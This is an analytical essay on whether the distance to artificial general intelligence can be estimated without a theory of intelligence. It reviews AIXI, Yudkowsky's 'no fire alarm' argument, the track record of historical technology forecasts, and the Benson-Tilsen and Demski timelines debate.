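# Can machine-learning researchers estimate how far current methods are from general intelligence without a theory of it?

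## What would have to be known to measure the distance to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work at human level or better. Many machine-learning researchers believe that current methods lack something AGI would need, and many also estimate roughly how many years it will take to supply, but the estimate does not follow from the belief. A researcher who watches a system repeat the same mistake can correctly conclude that it does not learn from experience, without knowing whether the fix needs a few months of engineering or a discovery that is fifty years away.

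Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, in which 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. Respondents would have given the same answer whether they thought the field lacked a single idea or had spent a decade on the wrong approach. Distinguishing between these cases would take an account of what general intelligence requires, and no such account is generally accepted.

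### The target and the starting point

The definition of AGI above combines breadth with level, but a system can have one without the other. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Requiring "most" work is less demanding than requiring the full range. Because researchers disagree over the definition, an estimate of distance means little until its author states which one it uses.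 Public claims about AGI often leave this out. When the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Surveys of researchers define two targets more exactly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) concerns occupations instead of tasks, and arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In a later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore work where being human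 is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question's text excludes deployment. HLMI and FAOL therefore both concern what machines could do, and they sound similar, but respondents' average dates for them were about 70 years apart.

The starting point for the measurement is current methods, which are large neural networks that developers train on huge datasets, mostly to predict the next element of a sequence, and then refine by reinforcement learning (training by reward), along with the tools and software around them. Among the strongest results is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with the AI company Anthropic, developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude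 in about six weeks and released it in November 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that independent runs of proof-checking software have accepted it, although ordinary peer review lags behind and people still set the research agenda. The same generation of systems is weaker on messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on use inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes far shorter research tasks there than benchmark trends suggest. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as only "almost" AGI, even on a definition restricted to intellectual work at a computer.

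### Three meanings of "how far"

Sometimes the distance means how many conceptual advances AGI still needs and how hard each one is. The Russian news report *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises an essay in which Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind finds present systems limited in continual learning, modelling the world around them, decision-making and forming fundamentally new concepts. Researchers have not agreed on whether extending existing architectures can fix these weaknesses, so fixing them might require four new ideas, one idea that addresses all four, or none.

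Others who ask "how far" may mean the computing power, data, money and skilled labour that a system would need once the ideas were in hand. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, thinks all the remaining distance is of this kind. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports his view that models are held back from greatly surpassing people in every field by a lack of specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer by a lack of intelligence. Someone who agreed with Wang would think no ideas were missing, but could still expect a long wait if the know-how were scattered across thousands of trades. Running costs matter too. A machine that could do every task for a million dollars an hour would be AGI on the definition above but not HLMI, because HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers.

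Most people who ask the question want a date, and calendar time depends on both of the other quantities and on how fast the field closes each of them. A simplified calculation makes the dependence plain. Suppose that AGI needs *R* times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) that developers can apply today, and that effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year. The resource gap then closes after

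$$T_{\text{resources}} = \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

years. Genewein puts growth over the past decade at no less than tenfold a year. Hardware improvements contributed a factor of about 1.5, more efficient training algorithms a factor of three to six, and rising investment most of the rest. At tenfold growth a thousandfold shortfall takes three years. If investment stopped rising, hardware and algorithms alone would give a factor of between 4.5 and 9, and the same shortfall would take somewhere between three and five years.

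The formula is easy to calculate, but nobody knows the value of *R*. If an idea is also missing, the date depends on how long the field takes to find it, and there is no growth rate for estimating that. The total wait is roughly the longer of the two waits if developers can gather resources before the idea arrives, but closer to their sum if they need the idea to know what to build. With tenfold growth per year, getting *R* wrong by a factor of ten changes the forecast by one year. Overlooking a missing idea may put the forecast off by decades, or hardly at all if someone publishes the idea next month.

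Ideas and resources can also substitute for each other. A better training algorithm, for example, lowers the amount of hardware that AGI needs. Two researchers can therefore attribute the same system's shortfall to different causes, one to too little computing power and the other to too little insight, and both may be correct.

### What an adequate theory would supply

Measuring the gap to general intelligence would require a theory listing components that together suffice for it, with a way to check whether a system has each one. A researcher could then run the checks on the latest model and count how many it fails.

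The hardest part is knowing which components would together be sufficient for AGI. Researchers can sometimes argue convincingly that AGI needs a particular component, such as continual learning, and that current systems lack it. Each such argument sets a lower bound on the gap, but estimating the distance also requires an upper bound. Four known deficiencies could be all there are or four of forty, and researchers usually discover the next one when somebody builds a system good enough to expose it.

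A separate difficulty with the checks is that a system can pass a test of an ability it lacks if its training data contained something very like the test. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this criticism of giving machines the bar exam or the SAT, arguing in Scientific American that a high score does not mean the machine can do what a person with the same score could. Designing a better check requires knowing what the component is and how its absence would show, which again depends on the theory.

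A complete theory of general intelligence would let researchers identify which parts they lacked, but they would still have to guess how long each would take to invent. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who developed one of the few mathematical theories of general intelligence, hoped that a formal definition would let the field compare approaches rigorously and judge its overall progress. In the closing paragraph, however, he called it "virtually impossible" to predict the future rate of that progress.

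### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Hutter's work, with that of his former student Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, is the obvious place to look for the missing theory. Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions and distilled them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then made this exact. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define the intelligence of an agent as

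$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

$\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the score, and $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule that turns the history so far into a next action. $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can specify, probabilities included, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every additional bit. A 10-bit description gives a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit description gives about a millionth. The sum $\sum$ runs over every environment in $E$.

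The formula ranks simple cases the way one would want. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it earns reward at chess and almost nowhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. In its simplest version, AIXI picks its action in cycle $k$ by the rule

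$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $x_i$ stands for what the environment returns in cycle $i$, an observation together with the reward $r_i$. The rule is easiest to read from the right, where $q$ is a program that might be the environment and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. $Q$ is the set of programs that, run on a universal computer, would output exactly the returns $x_1$ to $x_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The rightmost sum runs over these programs and gives shorter ones more weight. The square bracket holds the reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle of the agent's life, $m$. The alternation of $\max$ and $\sum$ is a look-ahead that takes the best action at each step and averages over what the environment might return. The $\arg\max$ selects the action $a_k$ with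 the best result. AIXI learns because any program that conflicts with what has already happened drops out of the sum.

This is a complete specification of an ideal agent. It fails as a measure of distance, and the best-known reason is that nobody can run it. No program computes $K$ for every input, so no program computes $\Upsilon$ or AIXI's choices exactly; *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's longer account, calls this the model's major drawback. Hutter describes AIXI as "limit-computable", which means that a calculation can approach the right answer, but there is no way to tell when it has got there. Legg and Hutter reasonably reply that a definition is different from a test, since mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity although they can only ever check for some regularities. In defending the definition this way, they concede that somebody still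 has to build the test.

A deeper problem is that Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That may be right, but the engineering problem of AGI is largely to get good behaviour out of limited computation. Perfect chess also has a short definition (follow every line of play to the end, then choose the best move), but a programmer cannot use it to measure how close a program is to beating a grandmaster.

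The scale also lacks a mark for human level. Legg and Hutter say that it is hard to know how a person would score in complex environments, and they allow that the human score may not be far above that of some learning algorithms. The formula also doesn't specify what components an intelligent agent needs, since it depends only on the rewards the agent earns. A researcher who somehow obtained $\Upsilon$ for the newest Claude couldn't compare it with a human score or use it to work out what to add to the model.

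Attempts to make the theory practical have had trouble with the choice of reference computer. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and had to discard those that ran too long. They used each remaining program as a small environment and averaged an agent's reward across them. They warned that the lack of a standard reference machine matters because one resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They expected the choice to affect the test without ruining it, and Legg and Hutter had expected it to matter little for very capable machines. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues instead that a suitable choice can make any software agent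 come out as optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the theory's practice of giving simpler environments more weight.

By 2012, approximations of AIXI had learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small version of poker without being given the rules. Hutter called these results only the beginning, but he could not use his theory to measure how far they were from human-level work.

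### Five positions on the gap

Without a theory that can measure the distance to general intelligence, researchers have taken five positions on whether anyone can estimate it. Some hold that nobody can until the gap has nearly closed, because measuring it requires much the same insight as closing it. Others infer from the lack of a theory that AGI is a long way off. Many researchers name what is missing and estimate how many years it will take. One of them is Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, who expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Forecasters who work from data argue that steady trends in measurable quantities, such as training compute or the length of task that a model can complete, can substitute for a theory. The fifth position is that there is no single distance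 to measure, because AI systems are already far above human level at some tasks and well below it at others.

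## The view that the gap cannot be sized until it is nearly closed

The best-known case for this view is "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an October 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He was answering people who wanted to put off safety work until AGI was visibly close. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students sitting alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no such signal before AGI itself,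 partly because he thinks no earlier event will show how far away AGI is.

### The argument

Yudkowsky makes the case about distance in a few sentences. Written out as steps, with the third supplied because he leaves it unstated, it runs:

1. To say with confidence that AGI is decades away, a person has to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to obtain.
2. People are unlikely to have that knowledge until they have nearly all the pieces.
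3. If researchers already have nearly all the pieces, AGI is probably not decades away. If they don't, they lack the knowledge that step 1 requires.
4. So nobody is in a position to say with confidence that AGI is decades away.

Step 1 is stronger than it needs to be. A researcher who could show that one missing piece would take thirty years would know that AGI was decades away, however many other pieces were missing. To rule this out, Yudkowsky has to hold that nobody can reliably judge the difficulty of even one undiscovered piece. Step 2 is a generalisation about how past inventions came about, so it depends on the historical record.

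One of his three supporting points is that a technology arrives when the best-informed people work out how to build it, so what the average researcher knows is weak evidence about the date. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Fermi knew how to build it three months beforehand, but even on the day it started, a physicist outside the project could have thought it was fifty years away.

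He also thinks researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have now. He asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single computer science graduate to reproduce, in a week, anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. If that is right, the effort a result takes today is a poor guide to the effort it will take in 2030. This argument is persuasive for tasks that people can already do with great effort, but less persuasive if an idea is missing, because better software makes known methods easier to run but doesn't reveal new ones.

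Finally, researchers can honestly say "I don't see how to do it" whether a breakthrough is two years away or fifty, so they can't estimate the number of years left from that feeling alone.

The argument also applies to confident claims that AGI is near. Yudkowsky writes that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible beyond a year or two, and that the best forecasters of past inventions were probably the ones who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both when the invention was a day away and when it was decades away. The argument weakens the optimists' case more than the pessimists', because optimists must put an upper bound on everything that is missing, while pessimists need to show only that one missing piece is very hard.

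People inside the leading project are an exception, since they may be able to see that it is nearly finished. Demis Hassabis, who has forecast two to three years, might be one of them. However, an outsider cannot tell whether he is reporting what he can see or guessing like everyone else, and the head of an AI company has commercial reasons to sound optimistic.

Yudkowsky was less successful at predicting how researchers would talk. He described a scenario for the last years before AGI, which he admitted was too specific to be likely. In it, even unnerved researchers would say only that AGI was perhaps 15 years away, and the heads of major laboratories would still be writing articles against worrying about it. Several laboratory heads now publicly give much shorter estimates. His claim that no sign would settle the matter has held up better, since even announcements in September 2026 that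 AGI had already arrived did not produce agreement.

### The two-year question

Yudkowsky suspected that most claims that AGI was near or far did not come from any model of progress in machine learning. His main evidence was a conference panel where most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. During the question period, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years.

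After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by knowing something about the world. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" must refer to the trophy. Programs then scored 50% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% in two years by any technique.

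A few months later, a new method scored about 70% on the schemas. Yudkowsky, writing with a year of the forecast left, thought the panellist might be getting nervous. The forecast turned out to be right, but only narrowly. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, and the schemas soon stopped being a useful test.

The dishwasher forecast also held, and for longer. Robot makers have since published videos of machines unloading dishwashers, but companies choose which videos to publish, and one successful run doesn't show how often the robot breaks plates. The panellist didn't specify whose kitchen the robot would work in or how often it had to succeed, so there is no clear date on which the forecast stopped holding.

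Both answers were therefore correct over the period Yudkowsky asked about. This counts somewhat against his diagnosis, since people with no model of their field would have been lucky to get both right. He put more weight on the silence. He reasoned that anything impossible within ten years is also impossible within two, so a researcher who can rule out AGI for a decade should easily be able to name many lesser feats to rule out for two years.

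The inference is valid as far as it goes, but he had asked for the *least* impressive such feat, which is harder to know than whether one particular feat is out of reach. Most people are certain that their neighbour can't lift a car, but would hesitate if asked to name the lightest object the neighbour can't lift. Their hesitation doesn't make them wrong about the car. The panel showed that leading researchers were unsure what would be possible in two years' time, but not that they were wrong to place AGI well beyond it.

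### Flight and fission

For step 2, Yudkowsky relies on examples of people very close to an invention who thought it was remote: Wilbur Wright on powered flight, Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy, and Fermi on the chain reaction. All three remarks have a basis in the historical record, but the record is more complicated than Yudkowsky suggests.

In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright is supposed to have told his brother Orville that flight was fifty years away. Aviation Quotations, a collection of sayings about flying, traces the remark to Wilbur's own speech of 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. He said he had told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years", and that the experience had put him off prediction ever since. He was at the height of his fame, telling a modest story about a private conversation seven years earlier. The story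 may well be true, but nobody wrote the forecast down when he made it.

Wright's writing from the time suggests that he did not expect success to take half a century. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* includes the opening of his first letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, dated 13 May 1900, in which he says he has for some years been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". He also kept building aircraft after 1901, which most people would not do if they thought success was that far away. His remark about the half-century may have expressed a mood more than a considered estimate. That would still support part of Yudkowsky's case, because it would mean that one of the two best-informed people in the world could not tell from his own difficulties how close he was.

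Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day, The Times of London reported him as saying that anybody who hoped for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms" was talking "moonshine", according to the physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). A few days later, the journal Nature gave the phrase as "the merest moonshine". A cable in a New Zealand newspaper, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), instead reported that experiments had disproved the hope of releasing the atom's energy.

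Yudkowsky describes the remark as being about net energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until December 1938. As Backreaction explains, Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by the beam of a new proton accelerator, which was a hopeless way to generate power. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that he stressed a qualification, "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". With that qualification, the statement was correct. In a paper that Backreaction summarises, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared the release of that energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's reading is hard to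 prove because Rutherford would have been hiding his motive.

Rutherford's remark is better evidence for the point about tools. A careful scientist made a true statement about the methods then available, newspapers reported it as a judgment about the future, and the method that eventually worked was one his statement didn't cover. The remark is poor evidence that experts misjudge dates, because he didn't give one.

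Fermi's remark comes from a conversation in early 1939, soon after news of fission reached the United States. The physicist Leo Szilard had sent his colleague Isidor Rabi to ask Fermi whether a chain reaction was possible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells their exchange. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote when the outcome could kill you.

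The story comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), published almost thirty years after the conversation and four years after his death. Szilard had disagreed with Fermi and turned out to be right. Herbert Anderson, who worked on the reactor with Fermi, dates the first self-sustaining chain reaction to 2 December 1942, so the interval was closer to four years than Yudkowsky's three. Yudkowsky also turns Fermi's "ten per cent" into 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is fair, but it makes an off-the-cuff estimate sound like a firm denial.

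Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was also not obviously a bad one. Ordinary matter does not sustain chain reactions, so they would require unusual conditions if they were possible at all, and in 1939 nobody had yet shown that splitting uranium released enough neutrons. Events that a good forecaster gives a ten per cent chance happen one time in ten. Fermi was also estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, not when it would be achieved. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi did forecast timing a year later, when he said that net power from fission was fifty years off, but admits that he has lost the citation.

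Szilard himself is the obvious counterexample. According to the same web page, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, the month of Rutherford's speech. Nine years before the Chicago reactor, he could say what was missing, an element whose atoms give off more neutrons than they absorb. People who think foresight is possible have cited him for this reason. MIRI had the example checked, and *New report* (2015) announced a 72-page study of the case by Katja Grace, who also led the surveys of AI researchers.

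Szilard's insight only partly contradicts step 2. He knew what kind of thing was missing, but not which element would sustain a chain reaction, or whether any would. Until fission was discovered, he could not have said whether the search would take five years or never succeed. A researcher today who names continual learning as a missing piece may be in a similar position.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. In a report on lessons from the atomic bomb, Ord (2022) warns that the development of a world-changing technology depends partly on chance and might not go the same way twice. He recommends reading the bomb's history as one traveller's account of a nearby country rather than as a map.

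### Were the cases picked because they failed?

Yudkowsky's examples were selected, in the sense that he was looking for surprises. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, found similar selection in the wider debate about long-range forecasting. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he writes that most of the arguments he has seen are purely anecdotal: people who think such forecasting works list forecasters who were right, and skeptics list forecasters who were wrong.

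Yudkowsky has a partial defence, because he isn't claiming that "fifty years" usually means two. He grants that people also called flight decades away when it was, and that they were right. His claim is that experts say the same thing in both situations, so their saying it carries little information. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $S$ stand for an expert's sincere statement that a breakthrough is far off. Then

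$$\frac{P(\text{far} \mid S)}{P(\text{near} \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid \text{far})}{P(S \mid \text{near})} \times \frac{P(\text{far})}{P(\text{near})}$$

The left side is the odds that the breakthrough is far off, given the statement. The last fraction is the odds before the statement. The middle fraction is how often experts say "far" when it is true, divided by how often they say it when the breakthrough is close. Yudkowsky thinks this fraction is near 1. Suppose nine experts in ten say "far" when a breakthrough is decades away, and six in ten say it when the breakthrough is two years away. The fraction is then 1.5, and if the odds were even before the statement, the probability that the breakthrough is far off rises from 50% to 60%, so the statement is weak evidence.

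Wright's story, if accurate, shows that $P(S \mid \text{near})$ is above zero, but not how far above. More anecdotes wouldn't help without a count of the experts who saw their breakthrough coming.

Larger collections of old forecasts ought to do better. In the best-known one, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed one hundred innovations as "very likely" before 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale and found that fewer than half had come about in time. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the share at about 45%. The best predictions included direct satellite broadcasting and the pervasive use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.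 A futurist who regraded the list for the blog Hinesight, intending to be harsh, got much the same result.

Kahn and Wiener had expected a hit rate much higher than 45%. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, though it is not quite clear what they meant by this. Muehlhauser settles the point with a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so everything on the main list should have had a probability above 83%.

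Kahn and Wiener expected too much too soon, which is the opposite of Wright's error. Anyone who knew only the stories about flight and fission would get the wrong idea of which mistake is common. But a list of things that *will* happen can only be wrong by being too hopeful. It has no entries of the form "not for fifty years", so it can't be used to measure how often such forecasts fail.

Computing is also an exception. According to Albright, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, likewise finds that someone extrapolating the pace of change in 1966 would have overestimated progress in almost every field and underestimated it only in electronics. This gives some support to forecasting AI from hardware trends, a method that Yudkowsky has criticised elsewhere. It gives less support if general intelligence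 requires an idea that nobody has had yet, since predicting that businesses would use many computers did not depend on a new idea.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans, including predictions that things would stay as they were, with what later happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Forecasts of change and forecasts of no change did not differ significantly in accuracy. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. These results fit Yudkowsky's view that ordinary specialists can't see a breakthrough coming, but they can't test his exception for members of the leading project, who would be a tiny fraction of any such sample.

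Relying heavily on any of these numbers would be a mistake. Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded in 2019 that it is difficult to learn much from it. The forecasts were often too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that automation would progress by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could mean a chess computer or something that still doesn't exist. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, and they had little incentive to be accurate because nobody planned to check. There is also usually no simple rival method to compare the forecasts with, so a forecaster can score well just by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser makes this last complaint about the Kahn and Wiener results too, since nobody polled other experts on the same hundred items in 1967.

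The closest thing to a proper test that Muehlhauser found was the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to forecast politics and economics with stated probabilities. Their accuracy fell toward chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had first supposed. Tetlock thinks there is no evidence that such experts can predict anything but the obvious ten years ahead. The forecasts concerned elections, growth rates and defence budgets, so they are weak evidence about how well anyone can predict inventions. Yudkowsky's limit of a year or two for confident forecasts of a breakthrough is a reasonable guess, but none of this research establishes it.

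### Replies from readers

Several readers who replied to the essay accepted its practical advice but thought parts of its reasoning were unfair. One defended the panel's silence, arguing that to answer properly, a panellist had to decide whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99% and what counts as impressive, then search for the least impressive example, all in front of an audience. Hassabis was in the room, and Yudkowsky joked that Hassabis might have DeepMind do whatever they named. Panellists would gain almost nothing by being right and would look ridiculous if they were wrong. The reader thought that famous people stopping to think, and two of them then answering honestly, was behaviour to encourage.

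This reader also denied that long-range forecasts have to rest on short-range ones. Someone might believe that progress in machine learning will slow as problems get harder, or that machine learning is the wrong kind of method to produce AGI, however well it does at particular tasks. Neither belief implies much about the next two years. Another commenter compared this with climate science, which projects decades ahead although nobody can forecast the weather a month from now. The comparison is of limited help, because climate scientists have a well-tested theory of what drives the long-run average. An AI forecaster would need something comparable to be as confident.

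A third commenter objected that the sceptics' models can explain away any success. If every impressive result shows only that the task was easier than people had thought, then no result can count as evidence that AGI is closer, and the models are close to unfalsifiable. Worse, a forecaster who moves the date later after disappointments but never earlier after successes is breaking the rules of probability, because they could predict in advance which way their estimate will move.

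Yudkowsky partly shares the habit that this commenter objects to. He thought IBM's 1997 chess victory mostly showed that chess was easier than expected. But DeepMind's victory at Go moved him toward expecting AGI sooner, because the program used fairly general methods. That approach seems right, because how much a success should shift a forecast depends on how it was achieved. However, researchers have to judge which methods are general, and without a theory of general intelligence they will disagree about that too.

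One reader who thinks AGI is farther away than Yudkowsky does replied that most of her reasons did not imply particular dates, and that she had given inconsistent answers when people pressed her for dates. She still offered three reasons. Progress on benchmarks seemed to come mainly from more computing power, which made her doubt how much the algorithms had improved. She also thought systems were very poor at applying what they had learned from one problem to another. Finally, she expected intelligence to need something more like concepts or models of the world than the pattern recognition of neural networks, and said she could not predict how long this would take to find.

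She also answered the point about the best-informed people. When she read new papers from the top conferences, she was surprised about as often by how much the field could do as by how little. If secret research were far ahead of published research, she would not expect that even split, unless the secretive laboratories were unusually strategic about what they released.

She did feel confident in rejecting a narrower claim, that strong AI was five to ten years away and would need no concepts beyond those in print in 2017. Another commenter asked how low a probability she had in mind, because ignorance alone gives a low one. Until recently, he had spread 95% of his probability almost evenly over the next century and kept 5% for later dates, which puts only about 9.5% on the first ten years. Someone who knows nothing about the missing pieces can therefore be 90% sure that AGI won't arrive within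 a decade, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out this way around step 1. But the figure depends on the choice of a century. Spreading the same 95% over thirty years would put nearly a third of the probability on the first ten.

The ten-year period in the claim she rejected ends in October 2027. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had been introduced in a paper four months before Yudkowsky's essay. At least one of the concepts that current systems depend on was therefore already in print, though neither she nor Yudkowsky mentioned it.

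## The view that the lack of a theory shows the gap is large

Yudkowsky treats the lack of a theory as a reason to avoid confident statements about when AGI will arrive. Others draw the firmer conclusion that it is probably a long way off, because people rarely get a complicated machine to work before they understand how it could.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defends a version of this view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Abram Demski. Both had been researchers at MIRI. At different points in the debate, Demski put the chance of AGI within about five years at 50% or 60%, while Benson-Tilsen put it at around 1%. By AGI, both meant something more powerful than a human-level worker, and Demski meant a system that could do almost anything better than people can.

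### Piles of steel

Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas on the scale of gradient descent (adjusting a system in small steps to reduce its errors), probability distributions and universal computation. Evolution found the ideas behind the human mind by trying a huge variety of designs over a very long time. People have found only a few, and he does not think those are very impressive. Nothing prevents a pile of steel from becoming a bridge, but somebody has to understand loads and materials first, and he expects the same of silicon. He concludes that without strong evidence that the field already has most of the ideas, a forecaster should spread the estimated arrival date of general intelligence over many decades.

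The obvious evidence that the field does have them is the range of tasks that language models perform. Benson-Tilsen discounts it because of what he calls a missing update. People who saw a computer hold a conversation rightly concluded that someone had built a surprisingly general system. He thinks they should also have concluded that conversation takes less general intelligence than they had supposed. When a person talks fluently about an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person can work with its objects. The inference is much weaker for a model trained on mathematicians' writing.

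Benson-Tilsen also distinguishes copying an idea from coming up with it for oneself, which he calls having it "originarily". The idea does not have to be new. A small child works out what a chair is mostly unaided and later attaches the word "chair" to the concept, although billions of people have had that concept before. He thinks language models get their concepts largely by copying, and that general intelligence is the ability to come up with concepts for oneself.

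He thinks more human text would not supply that ability, because people write down very little of how they think. A mathematician publishes a tidy proof and leaves out the false starts and the ideas she dropped after half a second, so a model trained on the proof doesn't learn how she found it. Evolution had better feedback, because a genetic change could spread even if its benefits took twenty years to appear. Developers mostly train models on short tasks with clear scores, so he expects AI to be lopsided, strongest at tasks that can be scored quickly.

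He is more uncertain than this summary suggests. His earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives a median date of about 2075 and a 3% to 10% chance in the first ten to fifteen years. In the same passage he says he has "almost no idea" how much more understanding AGI needs. But ignorance alone would not produce a figure as low as 1% for five years. Even the commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who spread his probability over a century would have given the first five years nearly 5%. A figure of 1% also requires a positive belief that several ideas are missing and that each is hard to find.

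### Demski's replies

Demski had three main replies. The first was that AI companies have already changed their methods twice when the old ones were reaching a limit. Until 2022 they mostly trained language models to predict human text, which cannot take a model far beyond what people write. With ChatGPT, in November 2022, OpenAI added training on people's judgments of the model's answers. That raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is higher because judging an answer is easier than writing one. In September 2024 the first reasoning models were also trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, which raised the limit again, to what can be graded automatically. Demski thought another one or two changes of this size might be enough.

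Benson-Tilsen agreed that the companies would keep discovering things, but did not see how this helped to estimate the date. He compared Demski to someone who sees carriages with one horse, then two, four and eight, and expects a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because engineers invented several technologies unrelated to horses.

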